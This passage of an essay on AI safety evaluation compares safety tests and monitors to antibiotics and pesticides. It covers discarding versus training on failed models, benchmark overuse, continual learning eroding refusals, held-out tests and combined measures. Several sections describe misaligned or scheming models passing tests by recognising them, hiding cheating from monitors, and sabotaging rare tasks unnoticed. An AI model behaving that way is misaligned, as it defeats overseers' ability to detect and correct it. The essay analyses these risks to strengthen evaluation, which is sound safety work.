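A developer can use a test without training on it, by discarding any model that fails. A thought experiment discussed by AI safety researchers shows how much this can matter. A developer has a long list of training methods, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, and a test that passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer picks a method at random, tests the resulting model, and tries another method if the model fails.

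Of every 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass. So half of the models that pass are aligned, compared with 10% of all models.

Now the developer changes the training itself to penalize models that fail the test. Assume that every misaligned model that fails is very similar to one that is just as misaligned but passes. Training then needs to make only a small change for a failing model to pass, and the model stays misaligned. All the models pass, but only 10% are aligned.

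The earlier example of a scheming monitor gave a different result, in which penalising and discarding both left a 9% chance of a strong schemer. That example assumed that training removed weak schemers without turning them into strong ones. Real training probably falls somewhere between the two. If training truly corrects a share f of the misaligned models that would have failed, then

share of aligned models = 10% + 81% × f

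This reaches 50% when f is about 49%, so training on the test is better than discarding failures only if it truly corrects about half of the misaligned models the test catches. But only 18% of models pass, so a developer who discards failures needs five or six training runs on average to get a model that passes.

Discarding failed models avoids resistance because a rejected model has no influence on its replacement. When a drug kills most of a population, the survivors are the parents of the next generation. A developer who discards a model and starts again draws from the same list as before, so Lewontin's condition that offspring resemble their parents does not hold. It does hold if the developer builds the next model from whichever one passed, as in Eicher's simulation.

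The 50% figure assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. But alignment may turn out to be easy, so that most methods work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying until some model passes will eventually get one, but that model has only a 10% chance of being aligned.

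The number of failures is then very informative:

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | about 1% |

A safety report that says a model passed should therefore also say how many earlier attempts failed.

Discarding models that fail the test may also help little if the test is too weak or aligned models are too rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding failures raises the aligned share to just about 2%.

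A third objection is that developers rarely pick their next method at random. They look at earlier models' scores and try something similar to whatever did best. Over many rounds, this search for high scores could find models that score well because of the test's mistakes, much as training would.

### How quickly a test wears out

Machine-learning researchers have studied repeated use of a test for years, because thousands of papers report scores on the same few benchmarks. In theory it could do great harm. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) compares two ways of testing k models on n questions. If researchers choose all the models before seeing any scores, the error in the scores is at most roughly

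√(ln k / n)

If they use each score to decide what to try next, the error can grow to roughly

√(k / n)

With 10,000 questions and 1,000 models, these come to about 3 and 32 percentage points. Once there are as many models as questions, the second formula guarantees nothing.

In practice, the harm has been much smaller. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled pictures, by carefully repeating the original procedure. Models generally scored lower on the new pictures, but those that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, even though newer models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a similar result from Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning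 competitions. Kaggle's public leaderboards predicted the rankings on private data well, although thousands of teams may enter the same contest.

One explanation is that successive models tend to make similar mistakes, so each new score reveals little about the test. Another, from *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), is that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit. ImageNet's test set is also large, with 50,000 pictures. For a safety test with 100 scenarios, the theory would no longer guarantee anything after only 100 rounds of testing and adjustment.

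This is fairly good evidence for using a safety test to choose between models. It does not support training on the test, because the researchers behind these benchmarks chose models by their scores and were not supposed to train on the test pictures. The new pictures also came from the same source as the old ones, so the result can't be used to predict behaviour in very different situations, which was Anthropic's worry. A stable ranking is also less useful in safety work, because the absolute rate of misbehaviour matters and the best of several models may still be unsafe.

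Two recent papers give further reasons for caution. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) examines benchmarks that score several criteria, which users may weight differently. A single-score leaderboard is partly protected because developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best. With several criteria, there are many ways to be best, and over a certain range the number of test questions needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Safety assessments usually cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so the good record of single-score benchmarks may not apply to them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) adds that researchers usually adjust a model's settings on the same data they use for its final score, often because the official answers are secret.

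Software engineers have a similar problem. In *Adversarial Benchmarking*, Böhme (2026) warns that once a tool's maintainer checks every possible improvement against one benchmark, the tool's score on that benchmark may rise while its score on a hidden one stays the same or falls.

### The pesticide paradox

Tests can also stop finding problems because developers fix the ones they find. Beizer (1990), in *Software Testing Techniques*, called this the pesticide paradox and wrote that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that it can't deal with. Despite the name, software bugs don't become resistant, because they don't reproduce and running a test again doesn't change them.

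The effect needs only a mixture of obvious and subtle bugs. A hypothetical program has 80 obvious bugs and 20 subtle ones. Each round of testing uses new tests of the same kind, which catch 90% of the remaining obvious bugs and 10% of the remaining subtle ones. The programmers fix every bug the tests catch and introduce no new ones.

| Round | Obvious bugs at the start | Subtle bugs at the start | Share of all bugs found |
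|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 74% |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 14% |

The tests look much worse by the third round, but the program has improved from 100 bugs to 17. This is still selection-driven decay, because the fixes changed the population of bugs. It differs from resistance because the number of subtle bugs never rises.

A monitor for an AI model could lose recall in the same harmless way, as it did in the three-behaviour example when honest work earned more. To show that training has taught a model to hide its cheating, researchers would have to find more hidden cheating than before, and they would need a way to detect it other than the monitor.

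Even so, Beizer doubted that software keeps improving. His second law, the complexity barrier, is that programs grow more complex until people can barely manage them, so programmers add new bugs as they remove old ones. AI developers also add capabilities with each generation of models, which may make the remaining subtle misbehaviour more serious.

### Models that stay fixed after release

Drug resistance keeps spreading after approval because patients keep taking the drug, whereas a released AI model usually doesn't change in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), evaluate it and then deploy it. The evaluation stays valid until the next update, because users get the same model the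 evaluators tested.

Saved model weights give AI safety findings a large advantage over efficacy data. Nobody can repeat a 2008 fungicide trial on the same fungus, but anyone who still has the weights of a 2025 model can run the same test on it and should get about the same result. If the result differs, the test or its setup must have changed. The inference from that model to its successors weakens with time, but developers can check it by testing each successor.

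Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour, though. The developer may give the model new tools or instructions, and users may ask it for different things. People who want to get past its safeguards can also learn from one another. A model that refused 99% of last year's harmful requests may refuse a much smaller share of this year's, even though its weights haven't changed. The users have adapted, and they resemble a resistant population more closely than the model does.

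Continual learning, in which a model's weights change as people use it, would remove most of the advantage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Some users push back when it refuses a request, and many have legitimate reasons, such as testing their own company's security. The assistant learns that giving way usually satisfies people. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though no one has attacked it.

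The formula for the odds of resistance shows how this could look from outside. If the assistant complies with 1% of harmful requests at release, and the odds of compliance grow by half each month, it complies with about 10% after six months and 57% after a year. A test at release would have measured the initial rate correctly, but its result would be quite misleading within a year.

In a post, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its evaluated state, with an automatic new evaluation if it goes further. It also suggests continuous certification, in which regulators keep monitoring the model after approval. But the model could learn from constant testing, so it might learn to pass the tests. The Initiative also says that continual learning had not yet reached leading models on a large scale in January 2026, and was probably some way off.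 Features that let a chatbot remember earlier conversations don't count as continual learning, because they retrieve text without changing the weights.

### Subjects that can recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which explained part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on blackmail. Bacteria and mosquitoes don't recognise tests, though laboratory tests on them can mislead for other reasons, as the standard mosquito test did about bed nets.

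A score inflated in this way is wrong from the beginning, rather than decaying over time. Repeating the test doesn't help, since the model will probably recognise it again. In the example of discarding failures, suppose that half of the misaligned models pass, instead of 10%, because they recognise the test. The share of passing models that are aligned then falls from 50% to 17%. Testing the same models a hundred more times would make the pass rates more precise without raising that share.

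Awareness of being tested can also grow from one generation of models to the next, as it did during o3's capability training. Two models with the same score on the same test may then behave differently outside it. A change in awareness could also hide a real change in behavior, which makes comparisons over time less reliable than they are for pests or parasites.

### How failures come to light

Resistance eventually becomes visible because the patient is still ill after treatment or the weeds are still standing. Some failures are easy to miss, such as gonorrhoea that persists after the symptoms have gone, but doctors can test for the bacterium, which has no tendency to disguise the result.

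*Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) compares efforts to prevent antibiotic resistance in the 1940s with efforts to reduce risks from advanced AI. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. Researchers had already seen penicillin-resistant infections in 1942, and had produced resistance in the laboratory that same year by repeatedly exposing bacteria to the drug. Such experiments gave them quick feedback on how resistance developed.

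Feedback on policy was much slower. Stewart found no study from before 1957 that measured resistant strains outside hospitals. Britain allowed farmers to add antibiotics to animal feed in 1953, and an official report argued for a partial ban only in 1969. By then more than 80% of infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections, were resistant to penicillin. Stewart thinks this feedback was still enough to avoid the worst outcome for several decades, because resistance developed slowly. He concludes that efforts against resistance had much better feedback than efforts against AI risk.

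Quick laboratory results could also give false comfort. In 1948 the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka made resistant bacteria sensitive to penicillin again by growing them with sensitive ones. She argued for reconsidering the prediction that all staphylococci would soon be resistant.

Stewart wrote that researchers can't study superhuman intelligence in a laboratory because it has never existed. His comparison is less unfavourable to AI if it concerns today's models, because researchers can study those faster than anyone can study weeds. OpenAI can compare versions of a model from different stages of one training run, while soybean researchers need a new season for each measurement.

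Ordinary use provides worse feedback on AI than on antimicrobials and pesticides. Users may mistake misbehaviour for an honest error, and they have little to report if a model hides what it does. If a model sabotages one task in 10,000 and users notice one sabotage in 100, a million tasks would include 100 sabotages and produce a single complaint, which the developer might well attribute to a bug. A safety finding could be wrong for a long time before anyone noticed. Whether there is time to correct it also depends on how fast AI develops, a question Stewart leaves open.

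### Refuges, held-out tests and comparison runs

Developers deliberately keep a held-out test out of training, much as farmers leave a refuge untreated. The test preserves the developer's ability to notice that training has gone wrong, but it doesn't dilute unwanted behaviour in the way that susceptible pests from a refuge dilute resistance by breeding with resistant ones.

A closer copy of a refuge would be to leave some of the training unpenalised. If the developer in the example with three behaviours applies the penalty only in every second step, and visible cheating otherwise does as well as unseen cheating, the result after 20 steps is:

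| | Penalty in every step | Penalty in every second step |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cheating | 0.25% | 5.8% |
| Unseen cheating | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Recall | 3% | 44% |

The monitor remains useful, but there is more cheating overall and hardly any less unseen cheating. This part of the remedy doesn't carry over to training. Susceptible insects dilute resistance by mating with resistant ones, but behaviours don't mate, so visible cheating can't dilute unseen cheating.

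Held-out tests are still worth having. They work best when they differ from the training in kind as well as in their exact questions, like the assessment that exposed the limits of Anthropic's first training data. They become less useful if developers respond to each failure by training on something similar. Statisticians have designed ways to slow this, such as adding random noise to the reported scores. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, such methods allow quadratically more uses in the worst case. Very roughly, a test that was good for 100 uses might be good for 10,000. The calculation covers only learning from the scores, so it doesn't address the problem of a model that recognises the test.

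An unpenalised comparison run is more like the unsprayed plots in the soybean trials. The developer trains two models from the same starting point, with the same data and amount of training, and applies the penalty to only one. If the monitor's recall falls in both, something other than the penalty is responsible. This comparison is cleaner than a field trial, where wind can carry spores between plots. But a second full run of a leading model is extremely expensive, and smaller models, though cheaper, may not respond to the penalty in the same way.

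### Combining measures

Two safety tests can work like a combination of two drugs. In the example where models that fail are discarded, adding a second test that is as accurate as the first and independent of it would raise the share of aligned models among those that pass from 50% to 90%.

Making the tests independent is difficult. If misaligned models that pass the first test have a 50% chance of passing the second, instead of 10%, the share rises only to 64%. Evaluation awareness could defeat many tests at once, like a mutation that protects against both drugs. Adding more behavioural tests of the same kind would then help little. It is more useful to combine measures that fail for different reasons, such as a behavioural test, a probe of internal activity and a record of what the model did in ordinary use.

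It is also unclear how many of these measures developers should train against. Some researchers think that if detectors are numerous and varied enough, a model may learn to behave well more easily than it learns to evade them all. This is plausible, but a developer who trains against every detector has none left to check which of the two the model learned. With malaria, giving both drugs from the start protects each of them, but safety measures probably last longer if the developer keeps at least one out of training.

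Different measures may also disagree. Fuzzers are tools that look for bugs by feeding programs unusual inputs, and Böhme reports that the one that exercises the most code may find the fewest bugs. But bugs are rare, so counting them is unreliable. Ranking fuzzers by the code they exercised on one set of programs often predicted their ranking by bugs found on another set better than bug counts from the first set did. Serious misbehaviour in AI models is also rare, so counting it directly may predict the results of the next test less well than a more common sign of trouble would, as long as nobody trains on that sign.

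### Testing every new model

Surveillance is the easiest practice to transfer to AI. Health authorities that sample gonorrhoea strains in one city can't be sure that strains elsewhere are similar, but a developer can test the exact model it is about to release. It can also run the model far more often than anyone can sample insects. About 30,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, provided the test situations trigger it and someone can recognise it.

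Repeating last year's test on each new model is not enough, because the score may have improved through training on similar situations. Böhme argues that researchers should look for the conditions under which a technique stops working, instead of confirming that it works. Lynch and colleagues did this in 2026 by inventing new scenarios. This kind of search finds new failures, but the failure rates are hard to compare from year to year because the scenarios keep changing.

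A good programme would therefore test every model on both a fixed set of secret scenarios and fresh ones written each time. Evaluators would also run the fresh scenarios on saved copies of older models to see whether a failure is new or had previously gone unnoticed.
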